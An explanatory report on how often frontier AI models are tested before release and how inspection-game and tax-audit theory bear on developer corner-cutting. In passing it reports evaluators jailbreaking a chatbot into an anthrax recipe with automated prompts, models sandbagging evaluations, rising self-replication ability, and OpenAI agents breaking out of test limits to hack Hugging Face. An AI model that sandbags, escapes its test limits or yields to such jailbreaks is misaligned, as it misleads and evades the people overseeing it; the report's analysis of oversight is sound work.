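# How the frequency of safety testing affects AI developers when evaluators are few

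## Who tests frontier AI models before release, and how thinly are they spread?

Pre-deployment testing checks an AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it. It mainly concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies test their own models, and some also let evaluators, meaning outside people or organizations, test their models or check their safety practices. The US, the UK and the EU each have a public evaluator, and a few private groups do similar work.

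Most governments have systems for reviewing medicines and cars but no comparable system for AI models. The existing evaluators are small, and most get access to a model before release only if the developer agrees. They cannot test everything, so a lot depends on how developers behave when a test is possible but not certain.

### What a test looks for

Some tests measure what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 its staff found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times.

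Other tests measure how well a model's safeguards hold. The same article describes four of the institute's experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot declined when they asked for the ingredients in various ways. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

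Evaluators also look for abilities that a model would need to escape human control. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates on tests of self-replication (whether a model can make working copies of itself) rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute also tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during an evaluation. Successful sandbagging makes evaluations less reliable because the model looks safer than it is.

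Tests in different risk areas call for different specialists, and a thorough check of a model's hacking ability reveals little about its knowledge of pathogens. It therefore helps to count test opportunities instead of models. A test opportunity is one release in one risk area, whether or not evaluators test it. Suppose that six developers each release four models a year, and that each release needs checking in five risk areas. That makes 24 releases and 120 test opportunities. Evaluator capacity is the number of tests of a given depth that evaluators can complete in a given time. The definition includes depth because a quick run of automated questions takes far less work than a sustained attack by experts.

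### Two ways that testing can help

The more obvious benefit of testing is that hazards can be found and fixed. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, told The New York Times that his group shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also says that the institute tests systems before and after deployment and works with developers to strengthen safeguards it finds weak.

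The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. There is also some evidence that safeguards are improving. When its experts tested two models released six months apart, one model's safeguards took 40 times as much effort to break as the other's, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. It is hard to know how much of that gap is due to outside testing, since developers also work on safeguards for their own reasons.

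Finding and fixing hazards improves only what evaluators test. If they cover 12 of the 120 test opportunities in the example, a hazard in any of the other 108 is released with the product unless the developer catches it.

Deterrence could affect those other 108 releases. A developer that expects a possible test may do its safety work properly beforehand, even if nobody ends up testing the release. Evaluators want to deter developers from cutting corners, which means skipping or weakening safety work that a rule or the developer's own commitment requires. For example, a company might promise a full round of attacks on a model's biological safeguards and then run half of it to meet a launch date.

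Safeguards can fail even after honest and expensive work. The institute has found a vulnerability in every system it has tested, so careful developers' systems probably have flaws too. Deterrence can reduce only the flaws that come from cutting corners, so somebody still has to find the others.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The largest public evaluator is Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as part of what is now its science department. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, although The New York Times put its whole workforce at roughly 100. Pay is one constraint on its growth. Below the senior leadership, the institute pays at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

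DSIT (2026) stated in its annual report that the UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives about the same number for the two years from November 2023, or roughly 15 models a year. The number of pre-deployment tests must be lower, because the total includes some open-source models and the institute also tests models after release.

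If testers in the invented example evaluated 15 models a year and covered all five risk areas for each, they would reach 75 of the 120 test opportunities. If they covered one area for each, they would reach 15, or one in eight. The published totals do not show which is closer to the truth.

The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* on 30 November 2026 that the Budget had allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government gave only the total, so the share for testing is unclear.

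Despite its funding, the institute has no regulatory power over developers. Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, note that it cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before deployment, but describes its access as resting on the developers' goodwill. It is also somewhat unclear how much the institute sees once it has access. It advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

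### The US centre

The American evaluator is part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name that uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reports in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart. The UK institute's budget is £66 million, or roughly $88 million. Burke also reports that CAISSI has lost staff and has no permanent leader. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

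The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. In August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told Burke that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics or industry pressure soften the findings. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

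Some work connected with the centre is still made public. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of tests for judging the chemistry risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) identifies it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. Government agencies can use such a benchmark as a tool, but it is a poor substitute for a government report that a named model did badly, because such a report can drive away the developer's customers and damage its reputation.

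Cooperation with the US government is voluntary as well. Under President Biden, the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the centre. President Trump's administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor their self-policing.

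### The EU AI Office and the private groups

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough. From August 2026, the Act also lets the Commission fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require developers to get the office's approval before releasing a model.

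Among the private evaluators, METR, a research nonprofit in California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Neither has any legal power, and both depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they select. That is overstated, given the British institute's work, but the complaint is fair because developers outside the EU decide who may test their models. The discussion of how testing fails covers the further problems with auditors whom developers choose and pay.

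About ten other countries have set up bodies like the British one, but these probably add little to the testing of unreleased American models. When Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the US to receive it for safety testing.

### Seventeen days without access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model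 "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and said at the time that only a group of US organisations could use it. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the British testers.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, and the report was relayed by Reuters and in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was probably somewhat longer for Anthropic's models, since the company had begun withholding early access before the first report.

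For those weeks, the institute's chance of testing a new model from either company before release fell close to zero, even though it had the staff and money to do the tests. The US government got the first look instead, and its own specialist centre has a fraction of the British budget.

Voluntary access creates a second difficulty even in normal times. Developers that have cut corners have the most reason to decline a test, and they can lawfully do so. Refusing may bring bad press or make customers suspicious, but nobody has set the consequences in advance. After OpenAI agents broke out of their test limits in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and how confident the government was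 in the developers' own pre-deployment tests. The prime minister's statement of 30 November was still a request to the companies and an offer of help with independent evaluation.

### Why compare testing with tax audits?

Tax authorities have long had a similar problem, with few auditors and many returns. Taxpayers know more about their income than auditors do, much as developers know more than evaluators about how they trained a model and which checks they skipped. Tax authorities therefore have to rely on the possibility of an audit to keep people honest on the returns they don't audit. Economists have developed a theory of how this works. Tax agencies have tested parts of it in experiments with real taxpayers, but nobody has run similar experiments with frontier AI developers.

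The comparison with tax audits is inexact in some ways. A tax auditor can demand financial records, and the law sets the penalty for cheating. There are millions of taxpayers but only a handful of frontier developers, each with lawyers, engineers and direct access to government.

Four quantities carry over from tax auditing to AI testing. The test probability, *p*, is the chance that evaluators use a given opportunity to test; in tax it is the audit probability. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that a test catches a developer that has cut a corner. It may be well below certainty even for a skilled team, because breaking a model's safeguards does not reveal which safety checks the developer skipped. The sanction, *S*, is everything a developer loses if caught, including fines, delay, lost sales, legal liability and reputational damage. Outside the EU, much of it depends on the public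 hearing about the failure, so the end of published US reports weakens deterrence even if the centre tests as many models as before. The gain, *g*, is what the developer saves or earns by cutting the corner, for instance by reaching the market some weeks before a rival. Together, *g*, *d* and *S* determine how high *p* must be to make cutting the corner unprofitable.

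## How likely must a test be before cutting corners stops paying?

A developer that cuts a corner gains *g* whether or not anyone finds out. It loses *S* only if evaluators test that release in that risk area and the test then finds the problem. The chance of both is *p* × *d*, so the developer's average loss is *p* × *d* × *S*. Cutting the corner stops paying when this loss is at least as large as the gain:

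*p* × *d* × *S* ≥ *g*

Dividing both sides by *d* × *S* gives the deterrence threshold, the lowest test probability at which cutting a corner stops paying:

deterrence threshold = *g* ÷ (*d* × *S*)

In the invented example of six developers and 120 test opportunities a year, cutting a corner gains a developer $40 million and being discovered costs it $200 million. A test finds half of what is wrong, so *d* is 0.5. Cutting a corner stops paying when the chance of a test reaches 40 ÷ (0.5 × 200), or 0.4, so evaluators would have to use 48 of the 120 opportunities. If they use only 12, a developer that cuts a corner gains $40 million and loses an average of $10 million from being discovered.

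The threshold would halve to 0.2 if tests found every problem, so 24 tests would be enough instead of 48. It would double to 0.8 if tests found only a quarter of the problems.

All six developers face the same numbers in this example, so going from 12 tests to 36 changes nobody's behaviour, and the 48th test changes everybody's. In reality, gains vary between developers. If the six stood to gain between $10 million and $60 million, in steps of $10 million, their thresholds would run from 0.1 to 0.6, and 24 tests would deter the two with the least to gain. Extra testing would then deter developers gradually, but those under the most commercial pressure would be the last to respond.

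### The same condition in crime, tax and arms control

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Becker's probability of conviction corresponds to *p* × *d* here, because a test that misses the problem leads to no punishment.

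For an offender who cares only about average gains and losses, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment does not change the temptation to offend. But convicting people takes police and courts, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing. Becker therefore concluded that the cheapest way to deter such offenders is a very high fine with a probability of conviction close to zero. This idea is appealing when evaluators are few. In the example, 12 tests a year with a loss of $800 million would deter as well as 48 tests with a loss of $200 million. But this works only if the sanction can keep growing, and legal caps and bankruptcy limit its size.

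Whether a developer responds more to likelier tests or to larger penalties depends on its attitude to risk. Becker noted a common view among judges that certain detection deters more than severe punishment. In his model, this holds only for people who like taking risks, while people who dislike risk respond more to severity. It is hard to say which group a frontier developer resembles. A rich company might treat a $200 million loss as an ordinary business expense, and a struggling one might gamble on not getting caught.

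Allingham and Sandmo applied the idea to income tax in 1972. Sandmo explains in *An Evasive Topic* that hiding a dollar of income saves the tax on it but risks a higher penalty rate. Hiding some income pays if the tax rate exceeds the penalty rate multiplied by the probability of detection. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays when the probability of detection is below one half.

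Under the model, almost everyone should cheat, because realistic audit rates are well below 10%. Sandmo gives several reasons why people may not. Employers report wages directly to the tax authority, so hidden wages are almost certain to be discovered. Taxpayers may also overestimate the chance of an audit, fear the stigma of being caught or have a conscience. Developers lack at least the first of these safeguards, since nobody automatically reports a skipped safety check.

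Arms-control analysts use an equivalent condition. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a state obeys a treaty if its chance of escaping detection is low enough, given what it would gain by cheating and lose if caught. The paper also considers false alarms, which matter for AI because careful developers' models have flaws too. Suppose a compliant developer is wrongly blamed in one test out of ten and then suffers the same $200 million loss. Complying no longer fully protects the developer from that loss, so the threshold rises from 0.4 to 40 ÷ (0.4 × 200), or 0.5.

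### What a developer stands to lose

If the loss were a $1 million fine instead of $200 million, the formula would give a threshold of 80, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1. Even if evaluators tested every release and never missed a problem, the developer would pay $1 million and keep $39 million.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation against large frontier developers, including for breaking their own published safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Prosecutors might count several violations in one release, but they would need 40 at $1 million each to cancel the gain in the example, even if detection were certain.

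The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover. The table shows how the threshold changes with the loss when the gain is $40 million and a test finds half of the problems.

| Loss if caught | Deterrence threshold | Tests needed out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum per violation) | 80 | No number is enough |
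| $3 million (New York's maximum for a repeat violation) | 26.7 | No number is enough |
| $80 million | 1 | 120 |
| $200 million (the running example) | 0.4 | 48 |
| $600 million (EU maximum on $20 billion turnover) | 0.13 | 16 |
| $800 million | 0.1 | 12 |

The EU figure is a maximum, and the Commission may fine a company much less. A developer deciding whether to cut corners would care about the fine it expected to pay.

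The White House accord is voluntary and carries no fines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the six signatories met officials on 3 December 2026 and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also agreed to aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review their compliance. This adds some monitoring, but a company that falls short risks only embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

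Delay could cost more than the American fines. Suppose the $40 million gain comes from launching four weeks early, at $10 million a week. If evaluators catch the developer before launch and it only has to do the skipped work, it loses the four weeks it had saved, worth $40 million. The threshold is then 2, which is again impossible, because being caught only takes away a gain that the developer keeps whenever evaluators miss it. A delay would have to last 20 weeks to cost $200 million, and the British and American evaluators have no power to order one.

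Legal liability usually depends on somebody getting hurt. After a serious accident, a court could award far more than $200 million, and a record of skipped safety checks would help the people suing. But cutting corners probably doesn't lead to an accident in most cases, and a failed test alone rarely gives anyone a claim for damages.

Outside the EU, bad publicity may be the largest sanction. If a company with $20 billion in yearly sales lost 1% of them, its revenue would fall by $200 million, though its profit would fall by less. It is unclear how many customers would leave over a failed safety test, even if the evaluator published the result.

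Publicity also does little to stop a developer from cutting several corners at once. Suppose a developer gains a total of $200 million by cutting a corner in each of a release's five risk areas. Evaluators test each area with a probability of 0.4, and a test finds the problem half the time. The chance that they find at least one problem is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If every discovery costs the developer $200 million, the average loss is $200 million, which cancels the gain. If only the first discovery costs the developer anything, the average loss is about $134 million, and cutting all five corners pays.

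The balance between fines and detection can be very different under other laws. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same kind of condition to India's data-protection law. They assume that complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, and that a punished breach costs it the maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees plus 1 billion in lost reputation. The company should then comply if it faces even a 3% chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect failures matters more than the size of the fine. That conclusion makes sense when the maximum fine is 25 times the cost of complying. In the running example, California's fine is one-fortieth of the gain, so no improvement in detection could make the fine outweigh the gain.

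### Several chances to find the same problem

A problem that escapes one test may not escape the next. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a company with *n* safety controls, one of which is deficient. An auditor inspects *m* of them and finds a deficiency in an inspected control with probability *d*. The chance that the auditor picks the deficient control is *m*/*n*, so the chance of finding it is *dm*/*n* and the chance of missing it is 1 − *dm*/*n*. To escape for *c* rounds, the deficiency has to escape every time. The chance that the auditor finds it at least once is therefore:

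1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)^*c*

With 20 controls, 8 inspections and a detection rate of 0.8, the auditor has a 0.32 chance of finding the deficiency in one round and a 0.686 chance over three.

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that better tests or better targeting would help more than extra auditors. The formula alone doesn't support this, because *d* and *m* have the same weight in it and *d* can't rise much. Perfect tests would raise the one-round figure from 0.32 to 0.4, while doubling the inspections to 16 would raise it to 0.64. Their argument depends on price, because automated checks are much cheaper than auditors.

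The formula also assumes that each round has an independent chance of detecting a deficiency. If the auditor's method can never detect one in five deficiencies, the chance of detection over three rounds falls from 0.69 to 0.63. AI evaluators that reuse the same tests could have the same problem.

When a safety problem lasts across several releases, repeated testing can deter the developer even if each test is less likely. Suppose a developer saves $40 million once by never building a proper safeguard, and the gap remains through four releases. Evaluators get four chances to find it, so the probability of testing needed to deter the developer falls from 0.4 to about 0.11 per release. But a developer that skips new work for every release saves another $40 million each time. If each discovery costs it another $200 million, its savings and expected losses grow together, and the required probability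 stays at 0.4. Late discovery also means that the public has already been using the earlier releases.

### When evaluators respond to developers

So far we have treated the probability of a test as fixed, but evaluators choose what to test, and their choice depends on what they expect developers to do. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather. His main example was police and speeding drivers. Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game.

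To turn the running example into such a game, suppose also that a test costs the evaluator $1 million and that catching a cut corner is worth $20 million to it. The average payoffs, in millions of dollars, are then as follows.

| | Evaluator tests | Evaluator does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cuts the corner | Developer −60, evaluator +9 | Developer +40, evaluator 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer 0, evaluator −1 | Developer 0, evaluator 0 |

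If the evaluator always tests, the developer complies. Testing a developer that always complies wastes $1 million each time, so the evaluator stops. The developer then starts cutting corners, which makes testing worthwhile again. Whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one of them can do better by switching.

In the only stable outcome, called a mixed equilibrium, both sides choose at random with particular odds. The evaluator tests with a probability of 0.4, the deterrence threshold, at which the developer neither gains nor loses on average by cutting the corner. The developer cuts corners a tenth of the time. A test then has a 5% chance of a catch worth $20 million, so its average value equals its cost and the evaluator has no reason to test more or less.

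If the sanction doubles to $400 million, the evaluator needs to test only 20% of the time to keep the developer indifferent. The developer still cuts corners 10% of the time, because that figure depends only on what tests cost the evaluator and how much it values catching a violation. Tsebelis proved in general that a higher penalty reduces enforcement and leaves the frequency of violations unchanged. He accepted that a higher penalty can work at first. When the penalty for speeding rises, for example, drivers slow down, but the police notice and patrol less, and drivers speed up again. Rewards for obeying the law fail in the same way.

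The argument is sound, but some of its assumptions fit AI testing badly. Tsebelis assumes that police can patrol as often as they like, whereas evaluators who can run only 12 tests can't reach a testing rate of 0.4. Every developer in the example therefore cuts corners. If the sanction rises slightly above $800 million, 12 tests are enough to reach the threshold, and corner-cutting falls from 100% to 10%. When evaluators are this scarce, Becker's advice to raise the sanction applies better than Tsebelis's warning against relying on it.

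His police also have no reason to patrol when everyone obeys the law. But AI evaluators can find honest mistakes too, and if finding them is worth more than a test costs, the evaluators keep testing even when nobody cuts corners.

It also matters who receives the fines. Avenhaus studied ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the operator keeps the money. In his equilibrium, the share of passengers checked is the fare divided by the fine, and the share travelling without a ticket is the cost of a check divided by the fine. A higher fine therefore reduces fare dodging as well as checks, because each fare dodger caught brings the operator more. The actual rate of checks in Munich roughly matched the prediction, but fines brought in only about half the cost of the inspectors, when they should have covered all of it. Avenhaus suggested that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise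 the inspectors.

### Committing to a testing rate in advance

An evaluator can do better by announcing how often it will test and sticking to that rate. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call this leadership. The evaluator announces only the rate, without revealing which releases it will test.

In the mixed equilibrium, evaluators run 48 tests a year and developers cut 12 corners, of which the tests find two or three. If the evaluators credibly committed to 49 tests, a developer that cut a corner would lose slightly more than it gained on average, so developers would comply every time.

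A promised rate of testing is hard to maintain. Once developers comply, tests stop finding cut corners and start to look like a waste of money, so a government may be tempted to run fewer. Evaluators may also lose access to new models, as the UK institute did for 17 days in autumn 2026. The promised rate would be much easier to believe if the law required testing and guaranteed evaluators access.

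Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, found a similar advantage in a model of data deletion. Their auditor checks whether an AI company has removed people's data from a trained model as requested. Disclosing in advance how intensively the auditor would inspect was always more cost-effective than keeping it secret. In simulations that used real data, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the company's by up to 75% compared with an existing benchmark. An actual regulator's gains could be far smaller than these simulated ones.

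In the same model, the company is easier to catch when it deletes carelessly. It deletes less thoroughly as requests increase, so the auditor can even inspect less. If AI safety work is similar, evaluators will notice a skipped round of tests more easily than a round trimmed by a tenth, which would make small cuts the hardest to deter.

A fixed number of tests raises another problem, because developers can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and an inspected party who sees each inspection. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules while any inspections remain, but can break them without being caught after the last one.

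Suppose an evaluator can test only one of a developer's four releases in a year, and the test always detects cut corners. Cutting corners gains the developer $40 million if it isn't caught. If it is caught, it loses $160 million, even after counting that gain. Von Stengel's formula gives the first release a one-in-eight chance of being tested. If the evaluator hasn't yet used its test, the chance rises to one in seven for the second release and one in six for the third, and the fourth is certain to be tested. The evaluator saves its test for the last release five times out of eight, so a test remains possible all year.

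Committing to a testing rate in advance also has drawbacks. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, consider enforcement that can repair harm as well as deter it, as safety tests do when they lead to fixes. An enforcer that waits can match its effort to the violations it sees, so the value of committing first varies. An evaluator might reasonably promise a minimum testing rate and reserve some tests for releases that look worrying.

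Rewarding evaluators for each violation they catch could also backfire. In Tsebelis's game, a stronger incentive to enforce the law reduces violations. Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, found that it increases violations when the inspector moves first. A government that wants its evaluators to commit to a testing rate should therefore be wary of paying them by results.

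### An experiment with AI models as the players

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the inspection game to AI models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They trained one model to write code and another to check it, with rewards and penalties for each. In their theory, the equilibrium checking rate is the gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between the reward for good work and the punishment for bad work. This is the deterrence threshold for a check that never misses. A harsher punishment lowers that rate and leaves misbehaviour as common as before, just as in Tsebelis's game. The researchers found that players who learn gradually may never settle at the equilibrium, so they kept adjusting the rewards during training. This reduced false or made-up answers on programming tests by as much as 52% compared with their best alternatives. If developers and evaluators also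 adapt slowly, a testing rate that deters corner-cutting one year may need adjusting the next.

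## Do taxpayers cheat less when audits become more likely?

In experiments with real taxpayers in Denmark and Minnesota, people reported more income on average when an audit became more likely, with one odd exception among Minnesota's high earners. Most of the increase came from people whose income was hard to check. The researchers chose at random who faced a higher risk of audit. This avoids a problem with simply comparing places that have many audits with places that have few. Tax authorities audit more where they expect more cheating, so audits can look useless or even harmful in such comparisons.

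### The Danish experiment

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) studied more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. In the first year, the tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. It gave no warning, so the audits couldn't have influenced the returns under review. The audits therefore show how much people cheated under ordinary conditions.

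Danish taxpayers cheated far more on income that only they reported. They hid about 37% of it, but only about 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the tax agency. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so Danes hid roughly 2% of their income overall. People who have self-reported income may differ in character from people who only earn wages, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Most Danes seem to have paid their taxes largely because they had little chance to cheat.

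The following year, the agency sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves of the sample and no letter to the others. Some letters stated a 50% chance of an audit and others a 100% chance. This let the researchers separate the effect of a past audit from the effect of a threatened one. In such experiments, any official letter may change how people report by reminding them of their taxes or making them nervous. Everyone in the 50% and 100% groups received a letter, so a difference between those groups must come from the stated chance of an audit.

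Both past audits and letters raised self-reported income, and the letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit. Other income had almost no room for improvement because third parties already reported it. Kleven and colleagues concluded that audited people raised their estimate of the chance of detection. Some may also have learned from the auditors that they had been filling in the form incorrectly, which would raise their reported income even if the audit did not deter cheating. The letters avoid this problem because people learned nothing about tax rules from them.

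The researchers also found that a higher tax rate, which raises the gain from each hidden krone, increased evasion. The effect was small compared with the effect of tax rates on legal tax avoidance.

### Why most people comply when audits are rare

The simple model of tax evasion predicts far more cheating than Kleven and colleagues found. They could explain their results by extending the model to distinguish income that taxpayers report themselves from income that third parties report. In the extended model, the chance of detection rises with the amount a taxpayer hides.

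If someone earns $95,000 in wages and $5,000 in cash, she can hide the cash fairly safely. To hide more than $5,000, she has to leave out some of her wages. Her chance of detection then jumps from a few percent to nearly 100%, because the tax agency's computers check her return against her employer's report. She therefore reports at least 95% of her income, even if the agency audits almost nobody.

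A gradual rise in the chance of detection also limits cheating. Suppose that a taxpayer hides an amount *e* and saves tax on it at rate *t*. If the agency detects this, which happens with probability *q*, she pays the tax plus a penalty of the same size. Her average gain is:

*t* × *e* × (1 − 2*q*)

If *q* is fixed at anything below 0.5, she gains by hiding every dollar she can. If *q* instead rises by one percentage point for each $1,000 hidden, her average gain is largest when she hides $25,000, where *q* is only 0.25. She stops well before the break-even chance of 0.5 because hiding another $1,000 also puts the first $25,000 at greater risk.

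More generally, a taxpayer who cares only about average gains and losses stops where:

*q* × (1 + *f*) × (1 + *ε*) = 1

Here *f* is the penalty as a share of the evaded tax, and *ε* is the percentage by which *q* rises when the amount hidden rises by 1%. Both equal 1 in the example, which gives *q* = 0.25. When *ε* is large, even a low chance of detection stops people from hiding more.

No one reports on AI developers the way employers report wages, so the Danish figure of 37% is a better warning for AI testing than the overall 2%. However, we can't use it to estimate how much safety work developers skip.

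### The Minnesota letters

In an earlier experiment, Minnesota's revenue department told some taxpayers that they were certain to be audited. In January 1995 it wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers to say that it would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. The department then compared the change in these people's income and tax from the previous year with the change in a control group that received no letter (Coleman, 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*).

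The sample deliberately included many people with a good chance to evade tax. The department classed taxpayers as high risk if they had business or farm income and also paid estimated tax, which Minnesotans pay on income that isn't subject to employer withholding. For people with incomes up to $100,000, the table shows how much more the letter group reported and paid on average than the control group.

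| Group | Extra reported income | Extra state tax |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | $1,131 | $87 |
| High risk | $2,004 | $186 |
| Low risk | $670 | $36 |
| Everyone, reweighted to match the state's population | $573 | $41 |

The $87 was about 6% of the tax that these people paid, and the $186 was almost 10%. The reweighted $41 is a better estimate of what would happen if the department wrote to everybody, but it is less certain and was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Coleman also used a more precise measure, the balance that taxpayers still owed when they filed. The reweighted effect on that balance was $51, which was clearly significant.

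*Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) found a much stronger effect among people with more opportunity to evade. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for people without business or farm income who paid no estimated tax. Both findings fit the Danish results well.

There wasn't much missing tax to recover, which helps explain why a guaranteed audit produced an increase of only 6%. The federal tax agency estimated at the time that people voluntarily paid 93% of the income tax they owed, so perfect honesty would have raised payments by only about 7.5%. About 12% of taxpayers owed more than 86% of the missing tax, so an average effect across all taxpayers combines a large change by a few people with no change by most.

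Coleman searched for the groups that responded most. The strongest response came from high-risk people with middling incomes and large deductions, who paid $736 more in tax on average but made up only 1% of the state's taxpayers. Coleman acknowledged that searching this way tends to exaggerate the response, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller increase.

People were probably not just reacting to official mail, because a letter offering another 3,448 taxpayers extra help with their returns had no net effect on the income they reported or the tax they paid. The department also sent moral appeals to two groups of about 20,000 people. A letter explaining that most people pay honestly had a modest positive effect, while a letter about the services that taxes pay for had no detectable effect.

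### High earners who reported less

People with incomes above $100,000 reacted differently. Blumenthal and colleagues report that their declared tax liability "fell sharply" relative to the control group, while Coleman, describing the same experiment, calls the reaction mixed. The comparison included only 582 high earners, counting the control group, and their incomes varied enormously from year to year. Those who received the letter paid $288 less on average, but the standard error was $2,482, which is too large to tell whether the letter raised or lowered their payments.

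A statistical test that gives less weight to extreme changes did show a fall in both reported income and tax. But 21% of the high earners who received the letter declared extra items of income, such as interest on other states' bonds, compared with 13% of the control group. Some high earners apparently became more honest while others reported less.

In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) suggest that wealthy taxpayers may treat an audit as a negotiation. Someone with complicated finances can argue about what counts as income and which deductions are allowed. If an audit is certain, taxpayers who expect to make concessions have a reason to understate what they owe on the return. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it to explain a surprising result, so the same result can't confirm it.

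The group of high earners is small and its results are noisy, but high earners may resemble frontier developers more than the other taxpayers do. Developers also have expert advisers, and people can reasonably disagree about how much safety testing is enough. A developer that is certain to face an outside test might do less of its own safety work and wait for the evaluators to tell it what to fix. This would be most tempting if the only consequence of failing were having to do the work it had skipped.

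### Laboratory experiments

Researchers can test many audit rates more easily in a laboratory than tax authorities can on the public. In a typical tax evasion game, participants receive or earn some money, decide how much of it to report, and pay tax on that amount. The researchers then audit some of them at random and fine those caught under-reporting.

Players in these games comply more when audits become more likely. Tax Notes quotes a 2007 meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which 20 experiments "unambiguously" showed that compliance rises with either the fine or the probability of an audit. Malézieux (2018), in *A practical guide to setting up your Tax Evasion Game*, reviewed more than 70 papers and reached the same conclusion about fines and audits.

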